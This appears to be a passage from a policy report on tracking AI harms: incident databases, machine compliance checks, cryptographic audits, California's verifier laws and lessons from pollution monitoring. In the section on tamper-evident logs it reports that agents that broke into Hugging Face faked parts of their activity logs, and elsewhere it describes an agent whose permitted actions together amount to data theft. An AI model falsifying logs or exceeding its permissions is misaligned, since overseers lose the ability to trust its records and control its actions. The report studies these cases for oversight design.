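3. Another model reads three articles from leading outlets and fills in a summary, the country, the type of harm and its severity.
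4. Software compares the summary with those already in the database and picks out the ten closest. A model decides whether any of them belongs with the new event.

The AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. This could easily happen when a victim's family sues months after a death.

The MIT tracker starts from the AIID's reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model classifies them in two steps. The model first summarises each incident, identifies the harms, and assigns a risk type and a cause. It then rates the severity of each harm without seeing the reporters' commentary, because the commentary had led to mistakes.

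### The same events in two databases

These methods produce very different records of the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and the AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm.

| | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases involving individuals | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

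The remaining AIID records for 2025 were three safety tests and three general accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. The AIM's records included many duplicates and general stories about the problem. The number of records rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in the AIM, while the number of separate cases rose threefold in both, though from tiny numbers. The AIM has over six times as many incidents as the AIID but yielded half as many separate cases for 2025.

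The databases can also differ on whether an event counts as an incident. In 2024 ChatGPT briefly answered users in gibberish, and AIAAIC recorded this as an incident. Under the AIID's current rules, a wrong answer that nobody relies on usually counts as a product error, so the ChatGPT episode would probably qualify only if a source showed that it had harmed someone.

Researchers who agree that an event belongs in a database may still disagree about who was responsible. After hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AIID listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, because its rules allow attackers to count as deployers. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) replaced such labels with their own, based on the AI Act's definition of a deployer. The choice of definition could therefore change how companies rank by number of incidents.

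### How good the records are

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AIID and AIAAIC as they stood in May 2024. Only six fields matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC recorded the country and sector but had no equivalent of the AIID's field for who was harmed. Neither held enough information to judge severity reliably. Of six AIAAIC entries they examined, three might not count as incidents, depending on the definition. The OECD's definition would exclude one of the three, an entry about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions.

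Some AI incidents are inherently hard to record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and found several recurring problems. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and an editor could record it as one incident or as one for every family. A similar question arises when a translation program makes the same sexist mistake for thousands of users. Other facts, such as the exact version of a model, may be impossible to recover.

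Language models can now do much of the sorting. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a dataset of 9,001 incidents dating from January 2016 to September 2026, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to label them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 100 incidents, agreement between Opus and a human coder was 0.92. Agreement between Opus and a smaller Claude model was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a human is better evidence.

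Severity seems harder to label. In spot checks of the MIT tracker, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On a five-point scale, that could mean rating a moderate harm as catastrophic. The checks date from early 2025 and models have improved much since then, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the tracker.

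Better labels can't add incidents that the news didn't report. Mengesha and colleagues, citing Rao and colleagues' NIST report among others, say that monitoring AI harms depends on raw counts from news-based databases. They list six filters that an incident must pass to appear in one. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and get that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and classify it as in scope. If each filter passed half of the harmful events that reached it, only one in 64 would appear in the database.

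Some events are much more likely than others to enter these databases. Of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC that Agarwal and Nene examined, 424 (47%) were in the United States and 21 (2%) in India, which has about four times as many people. Four named contributors had at one time submitted about half of the AIID's incidents. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones had made submissions, but most of them still submit stories they happen to read.

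Duplicates add to the distortion. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 news articles from the AIID, AIAAIC and the AIM to classify how organisations respond to incidents. It did not remove duplicates across the databases, so a famous incident could count several times while an obscure one counted once. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to suggest to the AIID's editors which existing incident a new report belongs to.

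### Harm without an event

The hiring tool's July update would probably not appear in any of these databases. The tool would shortlist 22% of women instead of 27%, about 500 fewer in every 10,000, but journalists would have no event to report. Even if a researcher discovered the pattern, it would count as an issue rather than an incident under the AIID's rules, because it is a statistical disparity with no identifiable decisions behind it. It could become an incident once a lawsuit or investigation identified the group of applicants affected.

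Incident databases also tend to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional difficulties rarely produce a discrete event that can be reported. The accounts in the collection all come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, not from children themselves.

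The AIID includes some harms to society as a whole. In one incident, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues consider such incidents among the most pressing to identify but also the hardest to analyse and compare, because it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed.

### Why a rising count is not a rising risk

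The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful events per use × share of those events recorded

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with chatbots in a year, ten in every million cause harm, and a tenth of the harmful ones reach a database. The database gains 100 incidents. Several different changes could raise that to 200 the following year, and a real increase in risk could leave it unchanged:

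| | Conversations | Harmful per million | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Use triples, risk falls by a third | 300 million | 6.7 | 10% | 200 |
| Press attention doubles | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| Risk doubles | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Risk doubles, press attention halves | 100 million | 20 | 5% | 100 |

If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third. Press attention is harder to correct for because it can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity can make individual failures less newsworthy.

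The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the AIM's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the total. These shares can also mislead, because a surge of stories about deepfakes would reduce the share of stories about privacy even if privacy violations were as common as before.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing denominator for chatbots and self-harm. They combined OpenAI's figures with data on web traffic and user numbers:

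| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of bad replies rose by two thirds while the rate fell by almost half. The result is shaky because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's measurements of its own models. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, use had grown and harm per use had fallen in only 59% of their simulations. Both had risen in 10%, and the trends were too unclear to classify in 32%. The calculation is still much more informative than the 12 records in the AIID, and it shows that a product can become safer per conversation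 while doing more harm overall.

### What the databases are good for

A database can establish that a kind of failure happens, which is enough to design a test for it, even if the database doesn't show how common the failure is. The AIID lets users look up past incidents by what a system was for, how it worked and how it failed. The vendor of a hiring tool could use it to find earlier failures of ranking software and write a test for each.

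Researchers also use incidents to check whether experts and companies are focusing on the right risks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a well-known expert ranking of security risks in language-model software with 6,639 recorded incidents, which three language models classified independently. Only 342 came from AIAAIC and the rest came from security databases, so the comparison is weaker for harms such as discrimination. An earlier study cited by Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and found that developers gave little attention to fraud and manipulation.

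Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves to investors. This is a good use of incomplete data, because checking whether companies disclosed known kinds of harm doesn't require knowing how often each kind occurs. The proportions might differ, though, for incidents that never reached the news.

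The databases are much less useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. One classification attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", which is not enough information for an engineer to repair the chatbot. To find out why an agent deleted the wrong files, an investigator would need the action log, which the developer or deployer holds and news stories almost never include.

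Public incident databases are unlikely to provide the first warning of a problem, since a journalist has usually found the story already. They more often help investigators connect cases. A regulator investigating a death linked to one chatbot could find similar deaths involving other companies' products, then demand the records that would show whether the cause was the same.

### What a common format would repair

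In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as what happened, where, who was affected and how severe the harm was. Countries can use the framework while keeping their own legal definitions and duties. The OECD's incident monitor, AIM, already fills in some of the criteria from news articles, and the OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly in the same format.

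If the AIID, AIAAIC and national regulators all used the same reporting format, researchers could combine their records far more easily than with six matching fields. Shared dates, system names and locations would help software find duplicates. A regulator in one country could also search for failures that a regulator elsewhere had already seen.

However, a shared format can't make people report incidents, and editors would still have to decide whether a thousand wrongly accused families count as one incident or a thousand. A field for the model's version doesn't help if nobody outside the company knows the version. The AIM's language model can fill in a form from three news articles, but it can't supply facts that the journalists didn't have. The format also wouldn't provide the usage figures needed to turn the combined counts into rates.

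## Checking compliance with rules by machine

Incident databases depend on what journalists find out. An auditor or regulator with access to a company's own records can check much more, and software can do some of that checking every day. But somebody first has to turn each legal rule into something a program can measure.

### From a legal rule to a test

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. The Act also requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. For stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, both duties start in December 2027. A program could check them roughly like this:

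| Step | Keeping logs | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rule | Keep logs for an appropriate period, normally at least six months | People can effectively oversee the system |
| Measurable requirement | Every ranking has a record, and no record disappears within six months | A trained reviewer sees each ranking before a rejection and corrects bad ones |
| Automated test | Compare the number of rankings with the number of records, and try to open old ones | Calculate how often reviewers overrule the tool and how long they take |
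| Stored record | Date, counts, result and version of the test | The same, plus the reviewer and the reason for each change |
| Judgement | Is six months long enough for this purpose? | Is the oversight effective? |

With a well-designed test, the program can check most of the logging duty directly. It should compare the number of rankings the vendor billed for with the number of records in the log, rather than just read the retention setting, which could be correct even if the logging software had crashed. If the vendor billed for 10,000 rankings and the log holds 9,400, then 600 records are missing. The program can also try to open 300 random records that are almost six months old. If it opens them all, the auditor can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of such records are missing or unreadable.

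A person still has to judge whether six months is appropriate. A rejected applicant might sue after a year, when the evidence could already be gone. But EU data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data, so a program that checked only for the six-month minimum would wrongly pass a vendor that kept every CV indefinitely.

Oversight is much harder to test. The Act expects reviewers to understand the system's limits, to be aware that people tend to rely on machines too much, and to be able to reverse its output. A log doesn't record any of this directly, so the program has to use a stand-in such as the share of rankings that reviewers overrule. Suppose that share is 2%. Very different reviewers could produce it:

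| Rankings that are wrong | Wrong rankings the reviewer corrects | Right rankings the reviewer changes | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The reviewer in the top row is perfect, and the one in the bottom row is changing rankings at random. Review times help a little. A typical time of four seconds per CV suggests that nobody is reading them, though a reviewer who takes a minute may be doing something else.

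Planting mistakes would give better evidence of how often the reviewer corrects them. If the employer slips 50 deliberately wrong rankings into the queue and the reviewer corrects 40, the reviewer's true success rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The employer has to remove the planted cases before they affect a real applicant, and reviewers who expect them may take more care than usual.

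Agents can take hundreds of actions for each one a person looks at. *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action may look harmless, but together they can amount to data theft. Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for this purpose, wants software to decide whether to allow each consequential action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and to record why. The software should also record its uncertainty, because a risk score of 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.45 calls for a different response from the same score with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

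In a reply to the post, Remy Wehrung objected that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung also warned that human supervisors can become desensitised. Sirkkavaara accepts that somebody has to justify the permissions, but argues that outsiders can't check the justification without a record of how the agent used them. The record is only evidence, and deciding whether the agent complied is a separate step.

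That evidence is worth little if someone can edit it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, faked parts of their activity logs. One protection is to include in each log entry a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite every later entry to match, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent hash. Hashes also can't reveal actions that the software never logged.

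### Records that nobody kept

Developers often don't log what an auditor would need. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed some interest in responsible AI. They searched the code for calls to any of 20 software libraries for matters such as privacy and fairness. Of the 5,733 calls they found, 5,120 (89%) concerned privacy and only 118 (2%) fairness.

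Counting calls is a crude measure, because a privacy library may need many calls to do one job. More importantly, developers generally did not log the results. They commonly logged model performance, but not whether the model treated groups alike, how strong its privacy protection was, or which inputs had most influenced a prediction. Projects with no visible interest in responsible AI probably log even less. Foalem and colleagues propose a list of measures that developers should log. Practitioners who answered a survey supported it, but only 22 answered, 0.8% of those invited.

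An auditor who has only a log of fairness scores must rely on the vendor's arithmetic. If the vendor instead stores each ranking with the applicant's sex, the auditor can recalculate the ratio, or calculate a different one if the original criterion turns out to be wrong. The raw records are therefore more useful than the scores, but also more sensitive.

Often no single company has all the records. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes AI products in which one user's request passes through five suppliers. The proposed system would send small programs to each supplier with temporary, read-only access. These programs would check settings, such as whether logging is on, without copying source code, prompts or personal data. Other software would search monitoring data for AI systems that the company's compliance staff don't know about. A language model would then turn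 the passed checks into documents for the board. Bandara and colleagues say gathering such evidence by hand typically takes more than 100 hours per audit.

The design is conceptual and has some gaps. A program that reads only settings can confirm that logging is on, but not that the logs contain anything useful. The search for unknown AI systems can't find systems that send no monitoring data, which may be the ones that most need attention. Documents based on passed checks should also list the failed ones. The employer in the hiring example couldn't even check the settings of the company that supplies the vendor's model, because it has no contract with that company and so no right to see them.

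### The example of cloud security

The US government has used automated checks on cloud computing services for more than a decade. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), set up in 2011, approves these services for federal agencies. An independent assessor examines a service before approval and again every year. Between assessments, the supplier scans its systems for known security flaws at least monthly and reports the results. The programme's long-standing rules gave suppliers 30 days to fix a serious flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a minor one.

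NIST's 2011 guide to continuous monitoring, Special Publication 800-137, describes the general method. An organisation decides what to measure and how often, collects and analyses the data, responds to what it finds, and revises the plan. In the guide, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, so a monthly scan can qualify.

Most of the evidence for what FedRAMP has achieved is about adoption. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that FedRAMP authorisations at 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. But 15 of those agencies also used cloud services from outside the programme, and one agency used 90 of them. The office also criticised the programme's monitoring of security controls as limited. None of this shows whether the monthly scans prevented any breaches.

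AI monitoring would also lack one of FedRAMP's main advantages, a public list of known software flaws rated by severity. Security researchers maintain the list, and a scanner can use it to check whether a supplier is running a faulty version. Nobody has a comparable list of faults in hiring models. FedRAMP has kept its yearly assessment even with the list of software flaws.

Researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German institute, have worked on a similar idea for AI called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment (CABCA). The provider and the assessor agree on the relevant risks and requirements, then set a measurement and a threshold for each. Software repeatedly takes the measurements and compares them with the thresholds, so the system's certificate depends on the latest results instead of last year's. For the hiring tool, a ratio of 0.73 in July could put the certificate under review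 within weeks.

### Proving a result without showing the data

Companies often refuse to show auditors a model because it is a trade secret, or data because it is private. A zero-knowledge proof could get round this by letting an auditor verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply the idea to a bank that scores people's credit risk. The proof shows that the approved model produced a particular score from approved input data, without revealing the model's weights (its internal numbers). The proof file is about 21 kilobytes, and the auditor's software can check it in a fraction of a second.

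To make the proof, the bank's software first rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. The bank then has to prove that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here C is the circuit, x is the public input and y is the public output. The public information includes a fingerprint of the approved model, so the bank can't substitute another one in the proof. It also includes a single fingerprint for the whole list of approved inputs, and the bank proves that the input it used is on the list. For steps in a neural network other than addition and multiplication, the bank proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table prepared in advance.

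The auditor can avoid repeating the whole calculation by using polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The software encodes every step of the calculation in a polynomial and commits the bank to it, so that the bank can't change it later. The auditor's software then checks the polynomial at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and there are roughly 10⁷⁶ to choose from, so a false calculation would almost certainly fail. In practice, the software derives the random points from the bank's commitment, using a hash whose output the bank can't control, so the auditor can check the file months later without contacting the bank.

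Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the cost on a desktop computer:

| Model | Weights | Ordinary calculation | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple income predictor | 110 | 4.7 millionths of a second | 0.61 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Small neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | 6.7 millionths of a second | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Image classifiers of five sizes | 415,000 to 3.5 million | Not reported | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds | Not reported |

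Proving a credit score takes about 110,000 times as long as calculating it, but a bank that scored 10,000 people a day could prove each day's scores in about two hours on one such computer. The proof times for the five image classifiers were nearly constant only because the software pads each circuit to a standard size, and all five happened to need the same one. A large language model has thousands of times as many weights as the largest of them, so these results don't show that anyone could prove its answers with a reasonable amount of computing.

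The bank could save time by proving only a random sample of the scores. If it locks in all 10,000 scores beforehand and each score then has a 1% chance of being selected for proof, the bank makes about 100 proofs. A bank that had used the wrong model for 500 people would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one that had done so for only ten people would escape about 90% of the time.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested sampling, but their figures for the lowest rate, one proof per thousand scores, are unreliable because each run had only 300 inputs. For the credit model, the reported average use of computing resources is lower than for an ordinary calculation with no proofs, presumably because the software never selected an input to prove.

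A valid proof shows that the input was on the approved list and that the bank calculated the score correctly. It doesn't show that the information was true, so a score based on a wrong salary would still have a valid proof. It also doesn't show that the model is fair. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested only the correctness of calculations and left fairness to future work. The proof applies to a slightly rounded version of the model, which could matter for an applicant right at the threshold. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods they tested, although other methods should resist one.

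The most serious gap is that the bank could prove things about one model while using another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. The vendor of the hiring tool could keep producing valid proofs about its June model while the July model ranked the applicants. The auditor would need separate evidence of which model was running.

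### Joint computation and trusted hardware

Joint computation lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. Suppose an employer knows which applicants it shortlisted, a survey firm knows their sex, and neither may pass its data on. Each splits every value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 58 and −57 for a 1, and sends one to each of two servers. Neither server can work out a value from its own number, but each can add up the numbers it holds, and the two totals together give the sum of the original values.

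To count the women on the shortlist, the servers also have to multiply the employer's values by the survey firm's, which they do by exchanging more disguised messages. At the end, everyone might learn that the employer shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women, which makes the ratio of the women's rate to the men's 0.73. Nobody would learn anything about a particular applicant.

Simple counts like this take fairly little computation, and people have tried similar schemes. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one by Toreini and colleagues that calculates fairness measures from encrypted entries on a public board and can handle more than 1,000 participants. Each entry comes with a proof that it is in the correct form, but the proof doesn't show that the entry is true.

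Running a whole model by joint computation is much slower. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite one system that needed about 30 seconds and gigabytes of messages to classify an image. Another took 22 seconds to produce a word or part of a word with a small language model. At that rate, an answer made of 500 of these would take about three hours.

The privacy protection also fails if the organisations running the two servers secretly share their numbers. And the employer could submit a false list of whom it shortlisted, or calculate the ratio for a test batch it had ranked with a different model.

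Trusted hardware can show more directly which model is running. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. When a program and a model load into it, the chip calculates their fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor then checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches the approved model, a process called attestation. Studies cited by Scaramuzza and colleagues found that calculations on image models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as usual inside the protected area, which makes this method far faster than a zero-knowledge proof.

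In return, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the chip could expose the data or let somebody fake a result. The chip also can't check whether a CV is accurate. Attestation covers only the machine that performs it, so the vendor could run the approved model on one attested machine and process most applications on another machine with a different model. To prevent this, the attested machine would have to sign every ranking and the employer would have to reject any unsigned ones.

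A zero-knowledge proof can establish a property of a model, and attestation can establish that the same model is in use, so the two would work best together, as Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest. For most hiring tools, though, it would be simpler for the vendor to let an auditor inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement. Cryptography is most useful when the parties distrust each other too much for that, or when the law forbids them to share the data.

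### Language models as judges

Much compliance work consists of reading documents, which language models can do quickly. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino et al., 2025) tested how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems, and legal experts rated how well each extract complied with particular articles of the Act. The best models gave ratings fairly close to the experts' ratings, and models have improved a great deal since.

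Even when agreement on single articles is good, most complete assessments can contain at least one mistake. If a model judged each of 40 requirements correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 40 right for 13% of systems. Fictional documents written by a language model may also be easier to judge than a real company's files, which can be thousands of pages long and contradict each other.

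Even a language model that reads documentation accurately is checking only a description of the system. The hiring tool's documentation might state that a trained person reviews every ranking. A language model could correctly find that this meets the Act's requirement for human oversight, even if the reviewers spend four seconds on each CV. It would be more useful to give the model the logs as well and have it list contradictions between them and the documents, which a person could then investigate.

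### Who would do the verifying in California

Every method needs someone competent and independent to choose the tests and judge the results. In September 2026 California enacted two laws about who may do this. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of one, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the other. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then required the Government Operations Agency, which will administer both laws, to finish its preparations earlier.

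| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | "Independent verification organizations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks | Auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law |
| What it creates | A voluntary designation | A public register, compulsory for these auditors from January 2029 |
| Deadline for the agency in the law | January 2028 | January 2029 |
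| Deadline in the executive order | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| Rule on independence | The company may pay the verifier, but not on terms that depend on the result | The auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit |

Neither law requires AI companies to hire the auditors it regulates. SB 813 explicitly allows companies to develop and run AI systems in California without an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, but it doesn't decide the case. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (July 2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, noted that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits.

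The earlier, more ambitious version would have created a commission to write standards for AI systems themselves, including criteria for deciding which systems need ongoing monitoring. The final law instead has the agency set criteria for verifiers, who propose their own benchmarks, measurements and methods when they apply. The verifiers will therefore do much of the work of turning broad aims into measurable requirements. Two verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same hiring tool if one tested the shortlisting ratio and the other tested accuracy.

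The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had objected to AB 1405 partly on these grounds, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The new law supplies some rules of conduct. The public can report auditors for misconduct, and the agency can remove them from the register. But legislators weakened one rule. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bars this only during the audit. An auditor could therefore start discussing a job with the company the week after finishing, unless the agency decided that the law's general ban on conflicts of interest applied.

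Cost is also still a problem. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, based on the agency's figure for an earlier version of the bill. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out universities and small non-profits.

Investigating a frontier model can cost far more than that. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result, but free credits wouldn't obviously break that rule. But an investigator who needs $400,000 of credits from the company being investigated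 has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

California may soon make outside verification compulsory, as the Governor's November recommendations propose. The executive order asked for advice on placing verifiers inside AI companies' laboratories and having them regularly check that a frontier model can be shut down. According to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, Governor Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that another order the following week would help state agencies prepare for them. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom, has also promised to put independent verification into law.

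## How organisations behave when monitoring becomes continuous

A company that knows someone is checking its AI system every day may run the system better. Or it may only report more honestly, or put its effort into whatever the check measures. There is very little evidence about which of these happens with AI. Studies of AI monitors mostly measure whether the monitors detect problems and how fast, and don't compare the harm people suffer with and without monitors. Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to monitor and how much of the checking people should do.

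Monitoring has had individual successes. Anthropic, for example, used Clio to find and ban a network of spam accounts, but nobody knows how much harm those accounts would otherwise have done. A vendor whose sepsis model runs in 100 hospitals could measure the effect of monitoring by switching it on in 50 of them, chosen at random, and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence comes from other fields where researchers have made similar comparisons, mainly air pollution and trucking.

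### Cleaner air on measured days

US counties have to keep airborne particulate matter (fine dust and soot) below national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Measuring the dust usually meant collecting a filter and sending it to a laboratory, so the Environmental Protection Agency let many sites measure only every sixth day and published the dates a year ahead.

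Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on measured and unmeasured days. Other sites served as comparisons:

| Type of site | Pollution on unmeasured days, compared with measured days |
|---|---|
| Measures every sixth day | 1.6% higher |
| The same, after a month above the yearly limit | More than 7% higher |
| Measures every third day | Less than 0.3% higher, which could be chance |
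| Measures every day | No difference |

The average gap of 1.6% between measured and unmeasured days is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Measurements on a six-day cycle fall equally on every day of the week, so weekly traffic patterns can't explain the gap. Zou also found no gap around monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly follow the same calendar but have no legal limit. When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have measured, and the gap disappeared. Someone had apparently been reducing pollution on measured days, mainly when the county was close to breaking the limit.

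Local governments probably contributed to the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. But Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so other kinds of action must account for much of the gap.

With daily measurement, average pollution would fall by about 1.3% if counties made the same effort every day. If they could make that effort only occasionally, the air would be no cleaner, but official pollution figures would no longer be too low.

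An AI provider controls its product far more closely than a county controls its air, so it could respond more strongly to a known audit date. The vendor of the hiring tool could delay a doubtful update until after the January audit. Auditors could prevent some of this by checking on random dates. The Environmental Protection Agency chose a fixed calendar partly because random dates would have cost more to administer, but software can pick a random date at almost no cost.

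### Worse figures for the same air

China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality. Until about 2013, local environmental offices collected the readings and reported them without outside checks. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a network that sends their readings to the capital in real time.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of particulate matter, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. The air itself had probably not changed, according to an earlier working paper with the same title (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019). The stations kept the same instruments for PM10, and satellite readings showed no jump on the day of the switch. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities. Of the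 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had significant under-reporting, which tended to be worse where people were poorer and the air was dirtier.

More accurate figures may have helped residents protect themselves. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, although the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time.

A regulator that starts collecting data directly from AI companies' systems should therefore expect the number of reported problems to rise, even if the systems haven't got worse. If it punishes the first companies to connect for their bad figures, others will try to avoid connecting. It will also need a measurement the company doesn't control, like the satellite data. For a chatbot, outside researchers could send test questions through an ordinary customer account. The hiring tool is harder to check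 independently, because only the vendor and the employer see the rankings.

Better data can also reduce air pollution. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) studies the effects of real-time monitors in China, using the central government's rules for placing them. Local officials took more action against polluting firms near the monitors and targeted it better, and overall pollution fell.

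### Readings with and without penalties

A randomised trial in Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat, tested continuous monitoring more directly. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) studied factories, mostly textile mills, that had to install devices measuring the dust in their chimneys. It compared 141 plants that had to start early with 139 that could wait. By the end of the trial, 97% of the early group with available data were sending readings to the regulator, and none of the plants that could wait were.

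The regulator sent messages and letters to the worst performers, then held meetings, and inspected a plant after four bad weeks in a row. But it couldn't legally punish a plant based on the continuous readings, because an inspector first had to visit and take a separate sample.

The researchers found no detectable effect on pollution. Plants in the early group emitted about 20 milligrams per cubic metre less than the others, against an average of 185, but the margin of error ran from 76 less to 37 more. An analysis of percentage changes was more precise and made a typical reduction of more than about 14% unlikely, though a smaller one is still possible. Forty per cent of the waiting plants had also installed devices, and if having one made a plant's operators more careful, the trial would have understated the effect.

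The same regulator later tried monitoring with automatic consequences. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the regulator ordered all 318 plants to install continuous monitors. It randomly assigned 162 of them to a market where each plant needed permits for all the dust it emitted. Plants could buy and sell permits, and any plant that ran short had to pay a fine.

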